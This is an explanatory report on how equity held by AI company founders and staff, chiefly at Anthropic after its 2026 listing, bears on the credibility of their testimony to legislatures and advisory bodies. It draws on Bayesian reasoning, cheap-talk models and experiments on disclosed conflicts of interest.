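# Equity stakes and the credibility of AI company staff in policy venues

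## Who speaks for AI companies, and what they own

Many of the people who advise governments on regulating artificial intelligence (AI) work for AI companies. Company executives and researchers testify to legislatures, comment on proposed rules and sit on official advisory bodies, partly because few outsiders know as much about how the most capable systems work. Many of them also own equity in their employer (shares or rights to shares), and a law on licensing, liability or chip exports can change what that equity is worth, so listeners have to decide how far to believe them. Governments and companies have tried several remedies: telling the audience about the equity (disclosure), keeping its holder out of particular decisions (recusal), granting official permission to take part anyway (a waiver), promising to give the shares away, limiting how much the shares can pay out, and holding no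 equity.

### Where they speak, and for whom

A policy venue is a place where officials gather information for a public decision. The most visible is the legislative hearing. A committee invites witnesses, who usually submit a written statement, read out a short version and answer questions in public. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023.

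A comment docket is the file in which an agency collects written responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. Anyone can submit a comment, and US agencies must answer the significant ones when they issue a final rule. A detailed technical submission can therefore influence the rule, even though nobody cross-examines its author.

Advisory bodies are committees of outsiders whom a government appoints to study a subject and recommend action. Members may work together for years and often shape a text before the public sees it. Some members serve as individual experts who owe the government their own judgment, while others openly represent an industry.

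Chief executives speak for the company in all of these places and owe it legal duties. Those duties are broader than usual at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its chief executive can therefore claim with some justice to speak for more than the shareholders, but the company's legal form doesn't change his own shareholding.

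Executives add to the confusion by arguing policy under their own names. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on his personal website, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), counted the company among the safety advocates that had pushed for transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on AI's effects on labor. A legislator reading the essay has no clear way to tell whether Amodei is speaking for himself or for Anthropic.

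Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and has long led its policy work, is the clearest case of a founder with a policy role. He appeared at a Washington summit in April 2026 as the company's head of public benefit, and its October filing lists him as head of the Anthropic Institute. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) interviewed him for National Public Radio about recent warning signs and what companies should do to reduce the risks, in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*. In October he called again for robust regulation and said that President Trump opposed the idea while China did not, according to AFP's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). Audiences hear a founder like Clark both as a company representative and as a person whose convictions predate the company.

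Heads of policy who are not founders are employees whose job is to win support for what the company wants. The role of technical staff is less clear. Officials call on them for facts, such as what a model can do or how a safety test works, and audiences can easily mistake them for independent scientists even when the company chose them to speak and approved their statements. Some speak in a personal capacity or after leaving the company, but former employees often keep their shares and so still have a financial interest in it.

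### How staff come to own shares

Young technology companies pay staff partly in equity because it takes little cash and gives employees a financial stake in the company's success. They usually grant stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a free share once they have met certain conditions.

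Employees come to own the equity they are granted mainly by staying at the company. This process, called vesting, typically takes about four years, and nothing vests in the first twelve months. Someone who quits or loses the job forfeits whatever has not vested. An employee whose equity is only partly vested therefore has reason to protect both the share price and the employer's good opinion of them.

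Bad news also affects older and newer options very differently. Suppose a share trades at $83. An early employee who can buy it for $3 has a gain of $80, and a 10 percent fall in the share price reduces that gain by $8.30, or about a tenth. A recent hire whose option price is $75 has a gain of only $8, and the same fall eliminates it.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, so companies arrange sales, often called tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. OpenAI has run several. The company chooses the date and terms, so until it goes public, it largely controls when staff can sell their shares.

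A public listing gives staff an ordinary market for their shares, but securities law and lock-up contracts delay sales. Cooley's *shares eligible for future sale*, a law firm's template for standard prospectus wording, describes shares that staff receive through options or stock units as "restricted securities", which holders can sell publicly only after registration or under an exemption. Lock-ups bar insiders from selling for a set period, commonly around six months, so that a rush of sales does not drive down the price.

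Anthropic staggered its lock-up. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35 percent becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 results, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. The first-day allowance, which also covered non-founder directors, officers, consultants and former employees, came to as many as 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Across all holders, about 1.3 billion more shares become eligible for sale on four dates between December 15 and February 2, with further batches after each earnings report over the following year. An employee who testifies in early 2027 may well want to end the conflict of interest but be unable to sell most of the stake.

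Anthropic also considered requiring rank-and-file staff to sell through preset trading plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Under such a plan, shareholders set the dates or prices of future sales while they have no inside information. This would address the suspicion that a witness timed a sale around a hearing, but the witness would still benefit from a higher share price until the last sale.

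### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could improperly influence a person's judgment, whether or not it does. Saying that a witness has a conflict describes the witness's position and does not accuse the witness of anything. An engineer with unvested Anthropic stock who advises an agency on licensing AI models has an actual conflict, even if the advice is flawless, because the stake is real and the rule could change its value.

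An appearance of conflict exists when outsiders have reason to suspect that a financial interest is influencing someone's advice, but none is. For example, a researcher who sold every share before joining an advisory committee may still appear conflicted if the press introduces them by their old employer's name. An actual conflict may make the advice worse, while the mere appearance of one can stop people from accepting sound advice. A remedy may fix either problem without affecting the other.

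Whether a financial stake influences a speaker improperly depends partly on the speaker's role. A chief executive at a hearing is there to put the company's case, and everyone knows it. A stake is a bigger problem when the speaker's role leads people to expect neutral expertise, as with a scientist explaining test results or a committee member appointed for independent judgment. A speaker's financial interest can also differ from the company's. An employee who plans to sell shares in February cares about that month's price, regardless of what is good for the company over ten years.

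### What the stakes are worth

Anthropic's listing produced by far the best public figures on any of these companies. The company began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after selling shares at $83 each. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, or about $93.5 billion including the underwriters' extra allotment. Press accounts commonly valued the company at $1.5 trillion at the offering price. The 13.4 billion shares outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion at that price, so the higher figure appears to include options, stock units and convertible notes.

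Each of the seven co-founders held between 237 million and 241 million shares after the offering, worth about $20 billion at $83 a share. Each had sold roughly 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million, less than 2 percent of the holding. All seven have pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy, but the pledges are not legally binding. Using the October filing, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, put Clark's stake at 242.3 million shares before the sale, slightly more than Amodei's. That count includes options and stock units due to vest within 60 days.

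The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second, which cut each founder's paper wealth by about $2.1 billion.

Anthropic separates control from financial interest. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the stockholder vote, and other employees get a class of stock that votes on a few limited matters. Neither carries economic rights. A trust elects most of the board, and the company intends its trustees to be financially disinterested. This structure doesn't change what a founder gains or loses when the share price moves.

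The figures for ordinary staff are large but imprecise. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) uses the final prospectus to value 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion in restricted stock units at $232.5 billion, based on a price of $83 per share. That comes to $43.9 million per employee, but the average is close to useless for judging any one person's stake. It doesn't subtract taxes or the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options, at an average price of $2.91, and it leaves out shares that employees already owned outright. None of the stock units had met their time condition when the company listed, so more than a third of the pool depended on people staying in their jobs.

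The estimates of how much employees hold come from models. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cited figures from Hill.com that put up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 above $100 million. Fore gave at least 400 above $100 million. If all of Hill.com's 2,800 are current staff, the median employee holds a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average, because early hires own so much of the pool.

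Anthropic's managers have evidently considered how holding equity affects employees. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) cites an Axios report that interviewers were asking job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy.

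The other companies offer much less to go on:

- **OpenAI** filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A confidential filing gives the public no table of holdings. Staff own equity, though Altman has said that he holds none directly.
- **SpaceX**, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, listed in June 2026. Roughly 400 current and former employees ended up with more than $100 million each, by Fore's account, but the workforce behind that number includes welders and rocket engineers, and nobody has published a separate figure for the AI staff.
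- **Google DeepMind and Meta** pay staff partly in shares of large listed companies, which employees can generally sell soon after vesting. Those companies earn most of their money from advertising, so a rule aimed at AI models should move such a stake less than it would move an Anthropic one.

An equity stake is direct when a person holds it in their own name and indirect when they hold it through a fund or another company. By Quiroz-Gutierrez's figures, Google and Amazon together held about $316 billion of Anthropic after the listing. A DeepMind researcher who owns shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, therefore has a small indirect stake in Anthropic, which competes directly with DeepMind.

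Almost no public information exists about the equity held by the people who do most of the policy work. US securities rules require a listed company to publish the holdings of its directors, its top executives and anyone with a stake above 5 percent, which usually excludes a head of policy. The public knows the size of Clark's stake because he is a founder. But Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic from the start and is often called a co-founder, does not appear in the ownership table and his stake is undisclosed, as Lichtenberg noted.

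### A founder, an employee and a salary

Three cases cover most of the range. The middle case uses $10 million, near the midpoint that Hill.com's upper estimate implies. The salary is the base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 that Anthropic advertised for staff software engineers in August 2026, without any shares.

| | Holding | Loss if the shares fall 10 percent from $83 | Other ties to the company |
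|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | About 240 million shares, $20 billion | About $2 billion | Joint control of the stockholder vote; reputation |
| Mid-level employee | About $10 million, some of it unvested | About $1 million | Unvested shares, lost on leaving; the job |
| Salaried employee with no shares | None | Nothing directly | The job and future pay |

Few employees at these companies are paid only in salary. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, of which $1.1 billion was stock compensation, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider. Salary-only employees are still a useful baseline for isolating what equity adds to an employee's ordinary loyalty. They have reason to avoid angering the boss, but they lose no money from a rule that cuts the company's value by a tenth unless the rule leads to layoffs or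 lower pay.

The shareholder who loses more dollars does not necessarily feel more pressure. A founder who loses $2 billion still has $18 billion and can live as before. The mid-level employee loses about three years' base pay and, if most of the stake is still unvested, might lose the rest by saying the wrong thing at a hearing.

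## How a stake can change testimony and what listeners should make of it

A shareholder can mislead a committee without lying or intending to. Some witnesses deliberately slant their answers, while others sincerely talk themselves into the view that benefits them financially. Sometimes money hasn't influenced the witness's opinion, but hiring, resignations and the company's choice of speaker have filtered out people who would have told the committee something different.

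### Shading, motivated reasoning and selection

Witnesses who want to slant their testimony rarely need to say anything false. Suppose a committee asks an engineer how long an outside safety audit would delay a new model, and the engineer privately expects anything from two weeks to three months. Answering only "It could take three months" is truthful but misleads the committee. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but that answer would be hard to prosecute. A well-briefed legislator could correct the impression by also asking for the shortest plausible delay.

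Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one would like it to be true. People do it mostly by checking unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. An engineer with equity might spot the flaws in a study that finds audits cheap, then accept an equally flawed study that finds them ruinously expensive. Penalties for false statements don't help, because the engineer believes every word, and experiments on paid advisers suggest that people are poor at noticing the habit in themselves. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described something similar among people in a Silicon Valley bubble who "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". A bubble can produce that belief in people who own no shares, so her remark doesn't show that equity is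 the cause.

Selection changes who speaks without changing anyone's opinion. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy specialists who worry about catastrophic harm from AI. Former staff said that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned over safety in September 2026 and spoke at a protest outside the headquarters on the day the company listed. When someone like Coxon leaves, the average view among staff moves closer to management's. Management then decides whom to send to Washington. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". A committee that takes its safety advice only from company staff won't hear from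 people like him.

Anthropic apparently tries to select in the other direction. Its reported interview question about the stock going to zero seems meant to find people whose judgment would survive a loss. Amodei has reportedly worried that the sums on offer make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. But candidates can guess which answer the interviewer wants, and Fore noted that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for the process. Claiming to be content with worthless shares carries no risk in the interview. The candidate who admitted they would be unhappy was more believable, because that answer put the job offer at risk. If interviewers reject such people, they lose honest candidates as well as greedy ones.

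Shading, motivated reasoning and selection need different remedies. Sharp questioning and the fear of exposure can deter shading. Selling the shares removes a motive for both shading and motivated reasoning, although a belief someone has formed over five years at a company will probably outlast the sale. Selection would remain a problem even if every witness sold their shares, because the company would still choose the witnesses.

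### What a 1 percent move is worth

At the offering price of $83, a 1 percent change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $199 million to a founder with 240 million shares and $50,000 to an employee with an assumed stake of $5 million. That assumption is modest for Anthropic. The median stake there may be about twice as large, and according to the estimates Cameron cited, the listing made nearly every employee a millionaire.

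These figures exaggerate the motive to mislead on purpose, because one witness seldom decides whether a bill passes. Suppose a bill would cut the company's value by 5 percent, and slanted testimony would lower the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point. The expected gain from slanting is 1 percent of 5 percent, or 0.05 percent of the stake. That is about $10 million for a founder and $2,500 for the employee. Few engineers would risk their professional reputation for $2,500, and they probably worry more about annoying their boss. But motivated reasoning can bias testimony without any such calculation, because an employee who wants the bill to be a bad idea will tend to read the evidence that way. For ordinary staff, sincere bias therefore looks like a bigger problem than deliberate slanting.

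Nobody could check afterward whether the testimony had raised the value of the witness's stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 10.98 percent on December 4, 2026, to close at $91.88. The rise added about $2.2 billion to a founder's holding and about $550,000 to a $5 million one. If a hearing moved the price by 1 percent, neither a witness nor a regulator could distinguish that effect from swings of this size.

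### How much to believe an interested witness

Listeners can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, to estimate roughly how much to discount testimony from a witness with a stake. They compare how likely the witness would be to give that testimony if the claim were true with how likely if it were false. The bigger the difference, the more the testimony should count.

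Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a bill is harmful. An unbiased expert judges such bills correctly 80 percent of the time, calling 80 percent of harmful bills and 20 percent of harmless ones "harmful". If the expert calls this bill harmful, the legislator should raise the estimated chance of harm to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80 percent.

Suppose a shareholder who is as knowledgeable as the expert says "harmful" 60 percent of the time whatever the truth, and gives an honest opinion the other 40 percent. If the bill is harmful, the chance of hearing "harmful" is 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.8), or 0.92. If it isn't, the chance is still 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.2), or 0.68. Hearing "harmful" therefore raises the legislator's belief that the bill is harmful only from 0.5 to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.68), or 0.575.

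If the same shareholder says "not harmful", the legislator can give the answer full weight. The shareholder says this only in the honest 40 percent of cases, so it is right 80 percent of the time, the same as if the unbiased expert had said it. Testimony against interest, meaning a statement that would cost the speaker money if acted on, carries special weight for this reason. US federal courts admit certain secondhand statements from people who cannot testify on similar reasoning, that nobody would have said something so damaging to their own finances unless they believed it.

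| How often the witness says "harmful" regardless | Belief that the bill is harmful, after "harmful" | Belief that it is not harmful, after "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30 percent of the time | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 60 percent of the time | 0.575 | 0.80 |
| 90 percent of the time | 0.52 | 0.80 |

More expertise restores little of the credibility lost to a stake. Even if the 60 percent shareholder had perfect knowledge, so that every honest answer was correct, an answer of "harmful" would raise the belief to only 0.625. The same answer from an independent academic who is right just 70 percent of the time would raise it to 0.70. Calling more witnesses from the same company doesn't help much either. Five shareholders whose biases and errors were unrelated would together outweigh one unbiased expert, but five colleagues who prepared with the same policy team are likely to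 share biases and errors, so their combined testimony is worth closer to that of one witness than five.

People disagree about how far lawmakers should listen to AI companies. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that governments are so short of expertise that they often don't know what questions to ask. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, answered that officials should collect all the information they can from companies but should not let them write the rules. These positions are more compatible than they first appear. Other people can often check an engineer's account of how a test works or where a model fails, so the stake matters less. But nobody can check the engineer's claim that a bill would be bad for the country, so the full discount for the stake applies.

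The 60 percent figure is invented, and a real listener has to guess it. A legislator who applies it to a scrupulous shareholder ends up with a confidence of 0.575 when the evidence justified 0.80. Honest shareholders therefore lose credibility because of the suspicion that others attract, which gives them their own reasons to want a remedy. Listeners should also consider that an executive might concede a point on which they have little to lose in order to sound believable on one where they have a lot to lose. A statement against interest deserves extra weight only if the speaker's loss would be substantial.

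### Cheap talk

The shareholder in that example followed a fixed habit, but real witnesses adapt to what their audience will believe, and audiences adapt in turn. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out where this leads in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender knows some fact about the world that the receiver doesn't, and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The talk is "cheap", meaning that any message is free to send and the receiver can't verify it. The two want somewhat different decisions, and both know it.

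A version of their standard example shows the result. Suppose the right degree of leniency for an AI rule lies between 0 (very strict) and 1 (very loose), every value is equally likely, and only the witness knows the right one. The legislator wants to set the rule at that value, but the witness, who owns shares, always wants it 0.1 looser. If the legislator believed the witness's number, the witness would add 0.1. If the legislator subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the witness would add more, so the legislator can't rely on exact numbers.

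The witness can still credibly report something cruder, which is only whether the right value is below or above 0.3. If the witness says "below", the legislator picks the middle of that range, 0.15, and if the witness says "above", the legislator picks 0.65. A witness who knows that the right value is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, and so gains nothing by switching messages. Witnesses who know that the value is lower prefer 0.15, and those who know it is higher prefer 0.65, so all of them tell the truth.

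The less the witness and the legislator disagree, the more precise the testimony can be. If the witness wants a rule less than 0.083 looser than the legislator does, the testimony can distinguish three grades. If the gap is 0.25 or more, the legislator can learn nothing from the testimony and does best to ignore it. The vagueness also hurts the witness, who would do better on average if they could promise to tell the truth and be believed.

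This suggests that a shareholder's testimony at a hearing can be believable on a broad question but useless on a fine one. A committee might reasonably trust a company researcher who says that a bill is unworkable rather than merely annoying, but give no weight to the same researcher's view that companies need fifteen days instead of ten to report an accident. The size of the stake doesn't determine how far the rule a witness wants is from the one the legislator wants. A founder with $20 billion who cares mostly about safety may want nearly the same rule as the legislator, while an employee with $5 million and a mortgage may not.

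False testimony carries some risk in practice, because witnesses return to the same committees, rivals and journalists contradict them, and some claims can be checked. A company can also hand over test results instead of assurances, and a person can give up valuable shares before speaking. All of these make testimony more credible because someone who was not telling the truth would have more to lose or risk from them.

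### When the direction of the interest is unclear

So far we have assumed that the listener knows which answer would raise the share price. That assumption is safe when an oil executive testifies about a carbon tax, but often not when the witness holds shares in an AI company. Without it, the listener can't identify testimony against interest, which was the best evidence in the Bayesian example. Suppose the shareholder gives an honest opinion 40 percent of the time, says "harmful" regardless 30 percent of the time, and says "not harmful" regardless 30 percent of the time. Either answer now moves the legislator's probability that it is right only to 0.62.

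The best-known argument about this began in October 2025, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay based on a speech. He said he was both optimistic about AI and deeply afraid of it, and compared AI systems to creatures that their makers do not fully understand. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and a technology investor who needed ethics waivers for the job, replied on X. He accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest companies bend regulation to serve themselves. He also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said hurt startups. Clark called the attack perplexing. Amodei then issued a statement saying that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported an exemption in California's AI law for developers with less than $500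 million in annual revenue.

The charge that founders could profit from the safety laws they call for is economically sound as far as it goes. Suppose a law costs every developer $50 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the law would take about 0.3 percent of that quarter's sales. It would take half of a startup's $100 million in annual sales. A large developer's founder could call for that law, pay the cost and still come out richer because smaller rivals would be hurt more. An exemption for small developers weakens the argument a good deal, since it spares the companies the law would otherwise crush, though a growing company would still face the cost on reaching the threshold.

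Anthropic's defenders reply that its positions cost it money, and they can point to its prospectus. The company told investors that rules it advocates could raise its compliance burdens or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors" (Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). It also warned that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

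A prospectus is better evidence than a speech, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements in it. But investors sue when a company omits a risk that later hurts them, and hardly ever over a listed risk that never materializes. Lawyers therefore include anything that could happen, without saying how likely it is or how much it would cost. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows Anthropic closely, thought that its prospectus instead played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. He also noted that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and wants such limits to apply to the whole industry. Shareholders can accept limits much more easily when every competitor faces them too.

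The company's fight with the Pentagon is stronger evidence because the losses actually happened. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, a term that could have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labeled the company a supply-chain risk. By June, the department was moving work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Kreps said that the real test of a public benefit company comes when the public benefit is expensive, and here management accepted the expense. Still, the dispute was about contract terms,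 so listeners can learn something from it about the founders' character but rather little about whether their advice on regulating competitors is disinterested.

Lansing explains the whole pattern less favorably, arguing that being loud about safety is good publicity and that Anthropic wants to keep control of how the rules are written. Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed the much weaker SB 53, which became law. That record fits Lansing's explanation, but it also fits a sincere preference for a lighter law. General arguments about motive tend to be inconclusive in this way, so it is more useful to examine one rule at a time.

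### Open-weight limits and mandatory audits

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Amodei's safety argument is that a developer who has released the weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. The capture argument is that Anthropic sells access to closed models, so limits on open ones would remove competitors.

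Both readings predict the same testimony, so the testimony gives listeners almost no help in choosing between them. A shareholder in a closed-model company who says that open weights are dangerous belongs with the 0.575 witness. The claim may still be right, and outside researchers can check part of it by downloading a model and trying to strip out its safeguards. Listeners should discount the shareholder's judgment that the danger justifies restrictions, and seek opinions on that question from people without the stake. Such people are not easy to find, because defenders of open models have interests too. Startups build products on open models, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser who defended open models to Axios, said that as a researcher he feared losing access to the Chinese ones. An Anthropic shareholder who testified that a particular open model was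 safe to release would be worth hearing, as would the founder of an open-model company who asked for limits, because both would be speaking against their own interests.

Positions on mandatory audits better help show whether a company supports regulation out of concern about safety or to protect its market position. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and that let the state attorney general sue companies and seek civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements. Anthropic itself would be audited, and a bad public report would especially embarrass a company that markets itself on safety. If strict audits mainly protected large incumbents, OpenAI should have wanted them too, but it endorsed the weaker version.

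A determined skeptic could reply that Anthropic may already do much of the required testing, in which case the law would cost it less than it costs OpenAI. Anthropic also loses nothing by endorsing a strict bill if it expects legislators to water it down. Listeners should therefore still discount the testimony somewhat, but much less than testimony on open weights, because an Anthropic shareholder who asks a legislature to let the attorney general sue Anthropic is at least plausibly speaking against their own interest.

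### What equity adds to other kinds of bias

People who think the concern about shares is overdone point out that everyone at a hearing is biased by something. Employees depend on their salary, enjoy the status of working at a famous company and feel loyal to their colleagues. Academics have grants and theories to defend, and campaigners have donors. Ideology may be the most powerful influence. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, and a person who believes that has much stronger reasons to speak out than a change in the share price.

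Equity can influence testimony beyond the effects of salary, status and loyalty. When a bill hurts the company, shares lose value at once and in proportion, while a salary usually stays the same. Salaries also have a practical ceiling, whereas a founder's shares can gain $2 billion in a day. A former employee whom a committee introduces as independent may no longer have the salary, status or loyalty but still hold shares, the largest financial interest of all.

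Equity can also make an existing belief harder to question. Anthropic says it is building a technology it considers dangerous because, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. To an employee who accepts this, whatever helps the company grow also helps the world, and a threat to the share price looks like a threat to safety. Such an employee never feels a conflict between money and conscience, and so has no occasion to notice that the equity may be influencing their views.

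Officials can find out how many shares a witness owns, publish the number, keep the witness out of a decision or require a sale. An ethics officer can tell an adviser to sell 60,000 Anthropic shares, worth about $5 million at the offering price, but has no comparable way to remove the adviser's belief that the company is good for the world.

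## What experiments and voting records show about interested experts

Bayes' rule gives the discount that listeners should apply to a shareholder's testimony, but it doesn't show how much they actually discount it, or how witnesses behave once they know the audience has heard about their shares. Psychologists have studied both questions by paying volunteers small sums to advise one another. Health researchers have studied how doctors read drug trials, and the votes of outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

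### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people are better off when they know about an adviser's conflict of interest. They asked 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to take part in an experiment on valuing six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote the estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The others had a conflict, because they earned up to $5.50 when the estimator guessed too high. In some of the conflicted pairs, a note in large bold type explained the adviser's incentive to the estimator.

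Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation with the same title, gives the averages:

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

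Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed the jar was worth. When estimators knew about the conflict, that markup rose to $7.10. Estimators became warier and guessed about $2.50 further below the suggestions, but the suggestions had risen by $4. Estimators' earnings fell by about a fifth, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

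Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations, which they examined further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect the audience to discount their advice, like the witness in the cheap-talk example. Disclosure may also give advisers moral license, so that they feel less guilty about misleading an audience they have warned. An engineer who would not exaggerate strategically might still be a little less careful after reading out a disclosure statement.

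The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Only 43 advisers had a conflict. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes more accurate than honest advice. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16. Estimators lost money because disclosure made their individual guesses less accurate, with some too high and others too low.

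Cain's follow-up fixed several of these problems. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses from photographs and detailed property data. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so advisers had a reputation to protect, and those who had to disclose a conflict wrote out the warning by hand. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who disclosed a conflict $255,394. This time, estimators who saw the warning discounted the advice significantly, which moved them toward the right answer, but the advice they received was further off to begin with.

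People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. For the US population, then 281 million, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, some read that it was random, and some read a vague boilerplate warning that the source might have had a motive. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A legislator who hears a witness say that audits would delay a model by six months may likewise start from six months, even while remembering that the witness owns shares.

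Laboratory results on disclosure conflict. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the reply fits researchers' view that professional bias is mostly unintentional. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to consider. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Company witnesses also have reputations, but they don't compete for a committee's business the way financial advisers compete for savers.

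### Listeners who follow advice they distrust

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) offered members of the public in Pittsburgh a choice between two lotteries with small prizes. In a pretest, 98 percent of people preferred lottery A. Some advisers would win a prize only if the person they advised picked lottery B. They gave that person a written recommendation, usually for B, and watched them decide. The people choosing could see every prize, so they didn't need the advice.

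The share of choosers who took the worse lottery, B, was 42 percent without disclosure and 76 percent when the adviser disclosed the conflict. Choosers who received the disclosure with a recommendation for B trusted the advice less (2.86 versus 3.35 on a five-point scale) but felt more uncomfortable rejecting it. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. "I gain if you choose B" sounds like a request for a favor, which is awkward to refuse face to face. Larger prizes, including a $50 voucher, did not weaken the effect.

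The table shows, for four of the experiments, the share of choosers who took the worse lottery. A dash marks a condition the researchers did not include.

| Setting | No disclosure | Third party discloses, adviser unaware | Third party discloses, adviser aware | Adviser discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 42% | – | – | 76% |
| Larger prizes | 30% | – | – | 75% |
| Different sources of disclosure | – | 43% | 60% | 77% |
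| Adviser leaves before the choice | 12% | – | – | 42% |

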